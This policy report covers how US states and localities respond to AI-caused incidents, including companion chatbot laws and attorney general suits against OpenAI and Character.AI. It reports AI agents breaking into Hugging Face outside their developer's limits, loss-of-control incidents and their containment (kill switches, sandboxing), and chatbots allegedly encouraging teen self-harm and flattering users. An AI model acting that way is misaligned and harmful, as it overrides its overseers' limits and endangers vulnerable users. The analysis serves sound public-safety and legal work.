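# State and Local Governments as First Responders to AI-Caused Incidents

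## Which state and local bodies respond when an AI system causes harm

State and local governments in the United States do most everyday public safety work. Counties and cities run the police, fire and ambulance services, and school districts run the public schools. Every state also has an emergency office that plans for disasters and coordinates the response, and an attorney general (AG), the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate companies and sue them on the public's behalf. Almost all of these bodies existed long before artificial intelligence was a public concern. They now respond to the harm it causes because the people affected live in their towns and attend their schools, and because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law assigning the job to someone else.

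### What counts as an AI-caused incident

An AI-caused incident is an event in which an AI system's own output or action is a substantial cause of harm, or of unauthorized access to someone else's systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a broader definition of harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The word "indirectly" covers cases such as a driver who stops an autonomous car from steering around a collision. But the OECD might count a break-in that damages nothing only as an "AI hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The first definition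 includes unauthorized access because a company that finds an AI agent inside its servers has an emergency even if the agent has done no damage.

Three kinds of incident call for different responses. In the most familiar kind, a chatbot harms the person using it. For example, a teenager might talk for months to a companion chatbot (an AI system built for ongoing, humanlike social conversation) whose replies encourage her to hurt herself. In a newer kind, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by running commands and using software) break into outside computers on their own, as OpenAI's agents did to the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In the third kind, a public body buys an AI tool that fails. A school's camera software might mistake a harmless object for a gun, leading armed officers to stop a student.

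An agent's break-in will often also be a loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer does not stop it in time. Some researchers reserve the term for much worse events. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be "extremely costly" or impossible, though he acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on a definition. Nearly everything a county or school district has to handle would fall short of that standard.

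A person who uses AI as a tool for a crime, such as a student who makes fake nude images of a classmate, is a borderline case under the narrower definition, because the person chose the crime but the system's output did the damage. Perset and colleagues classify this as "intentional misuse" and note that the system may have worked as intended. When there is a human offender, police can pursue that person under criminal law. Otherwise they have nobody to arrest, and the state has to turn to the company that built or sold the system, mostly through civil law.

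In practice, it can be hard to separate an attack by a criminal using AI from an attack by an AI agent acting alone. A criminal can give an agent a vague goal and leave it to choose the targets and methods, and the more the agent chooses, the more it contributes to the harm. Responders also rarely know at the start what caused an incident. A county clerk who finds the computer network down cannot tell whether the cause is a gang, a gang using an AI agent, or an agent alone, and she makes the same first phone calls in each case.

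### Why states act first

The US Constitution gives the federal government a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states. Most of the states' powers fall under the police power, a general authority to protect residents' health, safety and welfare. States use it to license doctors and close unsafe restaurants, and they need no special AI statute to use it when an AI product hurts people. Counties, cities and school districts get their powers from the state. Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which also surveys American practice, concludes that state AI laws generally stand unless Congress acts.

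Emergency management follows the same order. Disaster response in the United States is supposed to be "locally executed, state managed and federally supported", a phrase that members of a federal review council repeated in May 2026, according to the National League of Cities' *FEMA Review Council Final Report Signals Major Shift in Federal Disaster Policy* (2026). A county responds first with its own people and asks the state for help when it runs short. The governor can declare a state emergency, send state staff and equipment, and borrow more from other states. The governor asks the president for a federal declaration only if all of that falls short. The declaration can bring money and personnel from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

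That last step suits AI incidents poorly. The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-aid statute, limits a "major disaster" to natural catastrophes and to fires, floods and explosions of any cause. For a large share of the aid, FEMA also judges need by comparing the cost of rebuilding public and nonprofit facilities with set thresholds, as the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026) explains. An AI agent that locks a county's records leaves no damaged buildings to rebuild. The president can still declare a lesser "emergency" for almost any event, but the aid is more limited, and a county would be unwise to count on it.

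### The March 2025 order on preparedness

On March 18, 2025, President Trump shifted more responsibility for preparedness to the states. In the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), he declared that states, local governments and even individuals are best placed to take charge of it, with Washington in support. The order lists cyberattacks first among the risks, ahead of wildfires, hurricanes and space weather, and does not mention AI.

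Most of the order sets tasks for federal officials. They had 90 days to publish a National Resilience Strategy, 180 days to review policy on critical infrastructure and on keeping government running in a crisis, and 240 days to review national response policy and develop a register of risks to infrastructure. The order provides no money for states. It also does not change their legal powers, because an executive order directs federal agencies. The National League of Cities' *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) nonetheless describes it as placing "primary responsibility" on states, localities and individuals, and many of the people who would have to do the work have understood it that way.

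The White House's *National Resilience Strategy*, published in June 2026, about a year late, defines the federal role as "decisive reinforcement" for disruptions that truly exceed the means of states and communities. State and local governments must maintain enough capacity to manage incidents themselves. The strategy mentions AI only as something to build and deploy. It also calls for risk estimates based on realistic assessments rather than "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". A month before the Hugging Face break-in, many officials would probably have considered a rogue AI agent fantastical.

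How much states will have to pay for disaster recovery is still unsettled. In May 2026, the review council Trump set up to examine FEMA proposed higher cost thresholds for federal aid. The Congressional Research Service judges that the administration could make that change by itself, but that many of the council's changes to grant programs would probably need legislation. The council wanted to phase everything in over two to three years. FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, told emergency managers on October 20 that every state must hold "appropriate financial reserves" so that recovery doesn't have to wait for a federal declaration, and that changes could begin within six months. Spangler (2026), in *Will NYS be paying more for disaster relief?*, collected reactions in New York. A spokesman for Governor Kathy Hochul called any cut in disaster aid indefensible, and a regional planning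 chairman doubted that many municipalities, or even the state, had the reserves. The mayor of one flood-prone village thought local governments could reasonably save a little every year. Brown (2026), in *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*, found that states were unsure what support they could count on.

The disputed disaster money probably matters less for AI incidents than for hurricanes, since little of it would have gone to AI incidents. Skilled people are the scarcer resource. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Grant Program to Enhance State and Local Government AI Capacity*, a 2025 policy memo, warns that states and cities lack the workforce to "mount a uniform response in an AI-related crisis". Its evidence is partly indirect. Six in ten public-sector professionals in a 2024 survey named the AI skills gap as their biggest obstacle to adopting AI tools,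 which is a different task from responding to an emergency. The memo points to a better precedent in cybersecurity, where a grant program Congress set up in 2021 has given states almost $1 billion for planning and basic defenses. Route Fifty's *Preparing state CIOs for the future of cyber and AI defense*, a commentary by a security vendor's executive, urges states to press Washington for explicit guidance on roles, authorities and funding. His company sells to governments and gains from their worry, but the order's text does have the gaps he describes.

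### The stages of response

A public response to an AI-caused incident has seven stages, which overlap in practice.

Notice comes when someone in government learns of the harm, because a parent brings in a chat transcript, a hospital's network fails, or an AI developer files a report required by state law. In triage, officials work out what happened, whether it is still going on, and whether an AI system was involved. Containment stops the harm from spreading, for example by disconnecting machines or suspending a tool. Help for victims ranges from crisis counseling to restarting benefit payments. Investigation establishes the cause and preserves the evidence, and enforcement brings penalties or court orders. Learning means changing plans, contracts or laws before the next event.

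Computer security specialists use a shorter cycle. Gruetzemacher adapts the standard federal version (preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; review afterwards) to AI systems that have escaped control. His sequence separates containment from threat neutralization. That separation would be useful to a county, which would gain very little from containment if it reconnected its servers while the agent was still running somewhere else. He leaves detection and verification outside his framework, arguing that a response should work even when those go badly. This is less reassuring for local governments, because detecting and verifying incidents is much of what they can do.

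Reporting laws help governments learn of AI incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* presents California's and New York's reporting rules as a trigger for fast state action. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergency planning, responds that "reporting is not response". A report is useful only if some office has the people, plan and authority to act on it. The table lists the offices that might have all three.

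| Body | Stages | What it can do | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Containment, help for victims | Declares a state emergency, which frees money and staff and suspends some ordinary rules. Calls up the National Guard and asks the president for federal aid. | Emergency orders reach people and property inside the state, and many legislatures have narrowed these powers since the Covid-19 pandemic. |
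| State emergency office | Notice, triage, help for victims, learning | Runs the state's operations center, sends people and equipment to counties, and reviews the response afterwards. California's office also receives AI developers' incident reports. | Coordinates other agencies. It does not prosecute or sue companies. |
| State security chief (chief information security officer) | Triage, containment | Cuts state agencies' computers off from the network, brings in forensic specialists, and switches off AI tools that the state runs. | Counties, cities and school districts usually run their own networks. |
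| National Guard | Containment, help for victims | On the governor's order, sends cyber specialists to help restore public networks, and troops for ordinary relief work. | Has no general authority to enter a private company's servers. |
| Fusion center (an office that gathers threat information and shares it among police, federal agencies and others) | Notice, triage | Collects tips, compares them with other reports, and passes warnings to the police force or agency concerned. | Leaves action to the agencies it warns. |
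| Attorney general | Investigation, enforcement | Demands documents from a company and sues it under consumer protection law, the state law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Asks a court for penalties or changes to the product. | Cases take months or years, and a contested change needs a judge's order. |
| Police | Notice, triage, help for victims, investigation | Answer emergency calls, check on a person at risk, seize devices, obtain warrants for chat records, and arrest human offenders. | Have nobody to arrest when no person committed a crime. |
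| School district | Notice, containment, help for victims | Removes a tool from its schools, supports the students affected, disciplines students who took part, and calls parents and police. | Authority covers its own students, staff and contracts. |

None of the four bodies that the table lists for containment can directly switch off an AI model running in a company's data center. Each acts on the government's own networks and tools or on people and property inside the state.

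### Who holds the system and its records

A private company usually owns the AI system and its logs and employs the people able to stop it, and for most states that company is in another state. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found that even the federal government's AI plans leave questions of authority open, and it titled one chapter "A Public Problem in Private Hands". State agencies face the same problem and have fewer lawyers and engineers.

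How much a public body can do without the AI company's help depends on the kind of incident. If a public tool is faulty, the school district or agency that signed the contract can at least switch it off, and a well-drafted contract will require the vendor to hand over its data. If a chatbot causes harm, the family may have the conversation on a phone, but only the company can suspend the account across every device or show whether its safety filters flagged the danger. Public bodies have the least evidence and control when an AI agent breaks into a computer system. The victim sees strange traffic from rented servers and perhaps some altered files. The developer holds the record of what the agent was trying to do, and without that record an investigator may not know which developer to call.

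Local governments cannot carry out many of the containment measures Gruetzemacher proposes. For the least severe incidents, he lists automated kill switches, sandboxing (running the AI system in a sealed-off environment), human checkpoints, closer monitoring and isolation of the affected machines. A county can isolate its own machines, but the developer controls the kill switch and the sandbox. For more severe incidents, he proposes shutting down networks and cutting off computing power, which are decisions for national governments and a few very large companies.

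States have legal ways to get information from a distant company. An attorney general can demand documents, a judge can sign a warrant for records, and a legislature can require reports from any developer that does business in the state. California has an advantage because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. But legal process takes days at best and often months, and Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions. In the first hours, a sheriff or state security chief mostly depends on someone at the company answering the phone.

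## California's companion chatbot law and the state laws that followed it

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose users chat with fictional characters. His chatbot imitated a character from the television series *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. No state required Character.AI to report conversations like his to a public body. Her lawsuit and a second one in California strongly influenced the chatbot laws that states have passed since.

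### The Garcia and Raine suits

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Garcia alleged that the chatbot had sexualized conversations with her son and encouraged him to take his own life. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains that she asked the federal court to apply strict liability, which holds a company responsible for a dangerous product without proof of negligence. She also argued that the company had been negligent toward its young customers. The company's defenses included the argument that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as speech.

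Character.AI, its two founders and Google, all defendants in the case, agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review that ruling. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The terms are not public, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or ask to reopen the case. No jury decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. Character.AI announced bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, but the company says its service will keep running.

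Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to his parents for help and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated the terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

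The Raine case is now part of a much larger proceeding. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 suits over ChatGPT and mental health, so one judge handles the evidence and legal questions they share (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By December 1 the number had reached 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against the company in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

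### What SB 243 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243 on October 13, 2025. Most of it took effect on January 1, 2026. The annual reports begin on July 1, 2027, which the privacy group EPIC mistakenly gives as the law's effective date.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it probably covers general assistants such as ChatGPT, even though OpenAI doesn't market ChatGPT as a friend. The law exempts bots that companies use only for customer service, internal business or research; video game characters that can talk only about the game; and smart speakers that don't build a relationship with the user.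 Anyone who offers a covered chatbot platform to a user in California is an "operator" and has to comply, whatever their size.

An operator must say clearly that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. This probably adds little for teenagers, most of whom know they are talking to a chatbot. Character.AI already displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up.

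The suicide provision is stronger and covers users of all ages. An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website. It decides the rest, including how sensitive its detection is and whether the conversation continues after the notice appears.

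Some duties cover only users whom the operator knows to be minors. The operator must tell these users that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. A company that never asks a user's age can plausibly say that it did not know the user was a minor. The operator must also warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

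Starting July 1, 2027, operators must report annually to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department. They must disclose how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for handling suicidal users. The reports may not contain personal information, and the office must post the data online.

Finally, a person injured by a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. In a case like Adam Raine's, actual damages would far exceed $1,000. The fixed sum matters more in cases over small injuries, which few lawyers would otherwise take. SB 243 names no public enforcer, but it leaves other legal remedies in place, so the attorney general can probably still act under California's general Unfair Competition Law.

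On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companion chatbots for minors that were "foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm, according to a news story on ArcaMax. The industry group TechNet opposed even SB 243. Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California, which campaign for child safety, had withdrawn their support for SB 243 because of its "industry-friendly exemptions".

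### One conversation under the law

Suppose a 15-year-old in Fresno tells a companion chatbot in December 2026 that she wants to die. Under California's law, the company has to recognize the message as suicidal and show her a notice with a hotline or text line. Its protocol should also keep the chatbot from encouraging suicide. If the company knows her age, it must remind her to take a break after three hours of conversation.

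SB 243 does not require the company to tell her parents, her school, the police or the state about the conversation, or to keep the transcript. If she ignores the notice and keeps typing, the company can simply show it again.

The Office of Suicide Prevention first receives any record of her message in July 2027 at the earliest, when the company reports its count of referrals for 2026, which includes one or more from her message. If she had written in January 2027, the message would count toward the 2028 report, about eighteen months after she wrote. In either case the office receives only a total and has no way to find her, so the immediate response comes entirely from the company.

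Some companies protect minors in ways SB 243 does not require, and could stop without violating the law. OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's and alerts them if it detects signs of acute distress. Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended chats.

### Adam's Law, September 2026

On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety, Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. One requires social media companies to remove features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. Another, SB 1119, is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. OpenAI supported it. Parsons (2026) suggests in *Newsom Signs Landmark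 California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law* that companies may support such laws because safety controls cost money and they want their competitors to have to pay for them too.

The chaptered text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, is far more detailed than SB 243. Most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. By default, a child may use a company's chatbots for one hour per session and two hours per day. Also by default, push notifications are off and the chatbot may not carry memories between conversations, with a looser rule for 16- and 17-year-olds. Only a parent can change these settings.

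Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, flattering the child excessively, or discouraging the child from taking a health or safety concern to a suitable adult. Several of these provisions cover conduct that Garcia and the Raines alleged.

When a company determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat to herself, the law requires it to take at least one of two steps. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to hers, unless that would risk serious harm to her, or it can give her a direct connection to 988, the national suicide and crisis line, or an equivalent. A company that provides the 988 connection can therefore comply without telling a parent, although both Lecher and Padilla's office describe the law as requiring companies to alert parents when a child is at risk of self-harm.

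This would still be an improvement for the girl in Fresno, since tapping once to reach a counselor is easier than looking up a number. The company is required to notify a parent, where practicable, only after it knows that she has seriously harmed herself or died because of the conversations. It must then preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years, and it must also preserve them if it has already notified a parent of the danger. But a company that offers only the hotline connection, and never learns what happened next, appears to have no duty under this law to keep the record that her family or the attorney general would need.

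Adam's Law gives the state more ways to learn of harm, though none is quick. The attorney general must open a channel for consumer complaints about companion chatbots by January 1, 2028. Companies must have an outside auditor check their compliance by January 1, 2029, and every two years after that, and send the attorney general a summary. Companies with under $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032, a delay that probably covers most apps built specifically for companionship. Unlike SB 243, the law lets the attorney general and local prosecutors enforce it, and they can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

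SB 1119 also leaves a six-month gap in the rules for minors, probably by accident. It deletes SB 243's rules for known minors and sets no later date for the deletion, so the deletion takes effect on January 1, 2027, as California statutes ordinarily do. The replacement rules start on July 1. Between those dates, neither chapter will require the three-hour reminder or the measures against sexual content, although criminal law on child sexual abuse material will still apply. The suicide protocol stays in force throughout.

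The new protections apply only to users under 18. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' summary of eight of the suits against OpenAI. Five of those suits involved deaths, and three of the five people who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. California gives adults like them little protection beyond the SB 243 protocol.

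### New York and the other states

New York acted before California. Its legislature included an AI companion law in the 2025 state budget, and the law took effect on November 5, 2025. It defines companions more narrowly than SB 243 does, as systems that remember earlier interactions, ask emotional questions unprompted and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Like SB 243, it bars operators from offering a companion without a suicide protocol that includes crisis referrals. Its disclosure rule is simpler because operators must tell every user that the companion is not human, whether or not anyone would be misled.

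The two laws differ most in how a state can punish a company. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation even if no user was injured, so a company that ran for 30 days with no protocol could owe $450,000. Under SB 243's own remedy, the same company would owe nothing until an injured person sued. But New York's law gives families no right to sue and does not require annual reports.

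Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in 2026, effective in January 2027. The laws follow California's basic design, requiring disclosure and a suicide protocol, and both let injured users sue. Washington's law also requires more frequent reminders for minors. Federal proposals to override state AI laws have mostly exempted child safety measures, so companion chatbot laws have been among the less likely to be preempted.

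| Law | Main duties | Who enforces it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, AI companion law (2025) | Suicide protocol with crisis referral; notice to all users that the companion is not human, at the start and every three hours | Attorney general | Court order; up to $15,000 per day |
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Suicide protocol with crisis referral; notice if a user could be misled; three-hour reminders for known minors (until January 2027); annual reports from July 2027 | Injured users | Court order; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; attorney's fees |
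| California, Adam's Law (2026) | Age checks, time limits, limits on what a chatbot may express to a child, parent notice or hotline connection in a crisis, audits | Attorney general, local prosecutors, injured children and their parents | Up to $5,000 (negligent) or $15,000 (intentional) per affected child; actual damages in private suits |
| Washington, HB 2225 (2026) | Suicide protocol; notice to users, repeated every hour for minors | Attorney general and injured users, under the state's consumer protection law | Civil penalties; damages in private suits |
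| Oregon, SB 1546 (2026) | Suicide protocol; notice to users; annual reports to the state health authority | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

None of these laws requires a company to tell a public body about a particular child in danger. There is a reasonable case against a duty to report, since it would send police or child welfare workers to many homes over messages that a classifier had misread, and teenagers might stop confiding in anything that could trigger a visit. But without one, state and local responders depend on the family, or on the company's own judgment, to find out about the danger.

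### Free speech, vagueness and access

The main constitutional objection is that a chatbot's output is speech and a state may not dictate its content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, and companies can argue that a chatbot's fiction deserves the same protection. States can reply that these laws regulate the design of a product, which is how Garcia and the Raines framed their suits. They can also point out that courts have recently given states more room to protect minors online. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites, and a federal appeals court left most of California's earlier law on addictive social media feeds in place.

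Judge Conway's ruling in the Garcia case helps the states a little, but it was a preliminary decision by one trial judge in a suit for damages, so it does not settle whether a legislature can restrict what a chatbot tells a child. The same First Amendment defense has come up again in federal court. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack.

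SB 243 looks fairly safe from legal challenge. Courts tend to be lenient toward laws that require a company to state facts about its own product, and a hotline notice is close to that. Adam's Law is more vulnerable because its ban on simulated romance or excessive praise depends on what the chatbot says, though its drafters softened the ban by requiring only "reasonable measures". Parsons expects challenges if states pass more restrictive AI laws, and challengers would probably start with that ban.

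Vagueness is a more practical worry. The law firm Crowell & Moring gives the example of a hotel's virtual concierge whose main job, booking rooms, falls under the customer service exemption. But the exemption is limited to bots used only for such purposes, and a friendly concierge that remembers returning guests might be "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The firm is right about the wording, but the uncertainty seems to be a modest burden. A hotel that wanted to be safe could publish a short protocol and add a hotline notice, and only someone injured by a violation could sue under SB 243. The phrase "excessive praise or flattery" in Adam's Law will be harder to apply, because engineers have to turn it into a rule for millions of conversations.

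The access objection is that rules meant to protect minors can end up excluding them. Newsom gave this as his reason for vetoing AB 1064, writing that its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors from these tools altogether. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) notes that companion chatbots can provide support and comfort as well as cause harm.

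Adam's Law partly addresses this by letting chatbots give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, and by excluding notice to a parent when it would endanger the child. It handles adults less well, because a company that doesn't want to determine its users' ages can apply the children's protections to everybody, and it may not lift the time limits until it has actual knowledge that a user is an adult. A lonely 70-year-old could be cut off after an hour of conversation until she proves her age.

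### Whether referrals and age limits work

Crisis lines seem to help the people who call them. In *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (2007), Madelyn Gould and colleagues assessed suicidal callers at the start and end of their calls and again some weeks later. Suicidal intent fell during the call, and hopelessness and psychological pain kept easing afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so some callers might have improved anyway. It also included only people who had already called, so it doesn't show whether a notice in a chat window would lead someone to call.

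The Raine case shows that the number of referral notices can be a poor measure of whether users get help. If OpenAI's figure is right, ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times. Had SB 243 been in force, each referral notice would have raised the company's annual count, and the state could have read the total as a sign that the protocol was working. The counts will also be very large. JURIST cites OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week, so one weekly referral for each of them would come to more than 60 million a year worldwide. The share of notices that led to a call or text would be more useful. SB 243 does not require this figure, and companies cannot add it voluntarily because the reports may include only the information the statute lists.

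The time limits in Adam's Law have a plausible rationale. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so shorter sessions might keep a chatbot closer to its intended behavior. But this is not evidence that a one-hour daily limit prevents deaths. A teenager could also switch to another company's chatbot after an hour, because the limit applies to each operator separately.

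Age checks have been studied more on pornography sites, with discouraging results. David Lang and colleagues, in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), compared searches in American states that had passed age-verification laws with a statistical estimate of what they would have been without the laws. Searches fell by about half for the largest site that complied and rose by almost as much for the largest that did not. Searches for tools that disguise a user's location rose by about a quarter. The study measured searches by people of all ages, so it can't show how many of those who switched were children.

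Adam's Law may do somewhat better because it relies first on an age signal from the phone or computer's operating system, which a parent may have set up and a child can't change by typing in a false birthday. The signal would not identify a child using an adult's device. The companion apps most likely to ignore the rules are also the hardest for a state to reach, especially if they operate abroad.

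## State lawsuits against OpenAI and the Character.AI bankruptcy

Most state attorneys general have no chatbot law to enforce, or have one that has not yet taken effect. They have instead sued AI companies under consumer protection laws that mostly date from the 1960s and 1970s. By early December 2026, at least twelve states had sued OpenAI, eleven of them over harm to ChatGPT's users. About forty had also asked a bankruptcy court to limit what Character.AI could do with its users' private conversations.

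### How an attorney general builds a case

An attorney general's office usually learns of harm after it happens, through consumer complaints, news reports and private lawsuits. Several states began investigating Character.AI only after Megan Garcia sued over her son's death in 2024, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

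The least expensive step a state can take is to send a letter. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a coalition led by the Iowa Attorney General wrote to the company on August 4, 2026. It asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop the tests that had led to the break-in until it could show it could run them responsibly. A letter can't force a company to do any of this, but sending one warns the company that a lawsuit may follow, and a court can punish a company that destroys evidence after such a warning.

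A civil investigative demand is stronger. It works like a subpoena, and in most states the attorney general can issue one before suing and without a judge's approval. The company has to hand over documents, answer written questions or send employees to testify under oath. It can ask a court to narrow the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the attorney general has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

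OpenAI received a demand of this kind in June 2026 from a group that reportedly included 42 states. It covered advertising, features that keep users engaged, health data, minors and older users, model specifications, and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them), according to a lawyer's newsletter, theinnovationattorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. The demand arrived four days after OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock offering that could value it at up to $1 trillion. The timing probably gave the states some leverage, because a company going public must tell investors about serious legal risks.

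The legal tests for deceptive and unfair practices vary by state. In Florida, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits do not outweigh. As theinnovationattorney points out, an attorney general does not have to prove that any particular consumer suffered actual harm. This is the state's main advantage over families such as the Raines, who have to connect the chatbot to a specific death.

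If the state wins, the judge can order the company to change what it does, refund customers, and pay a civil penalty for each violation. The size of the penalty depends heavily on what counts as one violation. Florida's maximum is $10,000 for each willful violation, and "willful" includes cases in which the company should have known better. OpenAI could owe at most $300,000 in penalties if a court counted each of 30 misleading advertisements as a violation, but up to $200 million if it counted each of 20,000 children who used the product.

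States often work in coalitions to share the cost of litigation. Some also hire private firms that collect a fee only if the state recovers money. Steven Blankinship, Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, sought approval to hire Kibler Fowler & Cave on those terms to investigate OpenAI, arguing that the arrangement was cost-effective and in the public interest. Such an arrangement may be the only realistic way for a small office to litigate against a company as rich as OpenAI, but it gives the firm a financial reason to favor a large payment over a good safety rule.

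### Florida's suit

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI when it filed in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Four rest on the state's consumer protection law, and the others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. The state also sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on every count except fraud. It alleges that he personally chose which features to release and pushed out the GPT-4o model without enough safety review. Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation.

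Florida's main allegation is that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it was neither. The state quotes the company's advertising claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and contrasts it with Adam Raine's conversations with the chatbot. It also describes the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and injured six. The gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and how to operate his handgun, and ChatGPT answered. Other allegations, which have little to do with physical danger, concern invented court cases in lawyers' filings, bad tax advice, and advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm without mentioning that it makes mistakes.

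Another count concerns young children's data. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a parent's consent before an online service knowingly collects personal information from a child under 13. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. The state argues that violating COPPA is an unfair practice under Florida law, and it disclaims any federal claim, which makes it much harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

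The table groups Florida's main claims.

| Claim | What Florida has to prove | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practice | OpenAI's statements or omissions were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Whether broad promises of safety are specific enough to mislead anyone, and whether warnings inside the app correct them |
| Unfair practice | Substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh | How to weigh harm to some users against the benefit to millions of others |
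| Children's data | OpenAI knowingly collected data from children under 13 without a parent's consent | What the company actually knew about its users' ages |
| Negligence, defective design, failure to warn | ChatGPT's design, or the lack of a warning, caused injuries | Whether ChatGPT is a product, and what caused each injury |
| Public nuisance | OpenAI's conduct harmed the health or safety of the community at large | Whether nuisance law covers the sale of a lawful product |

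Nuisance is probably the riskiest of these claims. States used it against opioid makers and won very large settlements, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson because nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a legal drug. Florida's judges could take either view. The deception claims are stronger. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, from the privacy group EPIC, argues that no law has an AI exemption, which is hard to dispute for false advertising.

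### The eight suits of October 14

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in its own state courts on the same day. Bernard and Hendrix compared the complaints and found that the states share the same lawyers and that large passages are identical. All of the eight attorneys general except Arizona's Kris Mayes are Republicans.

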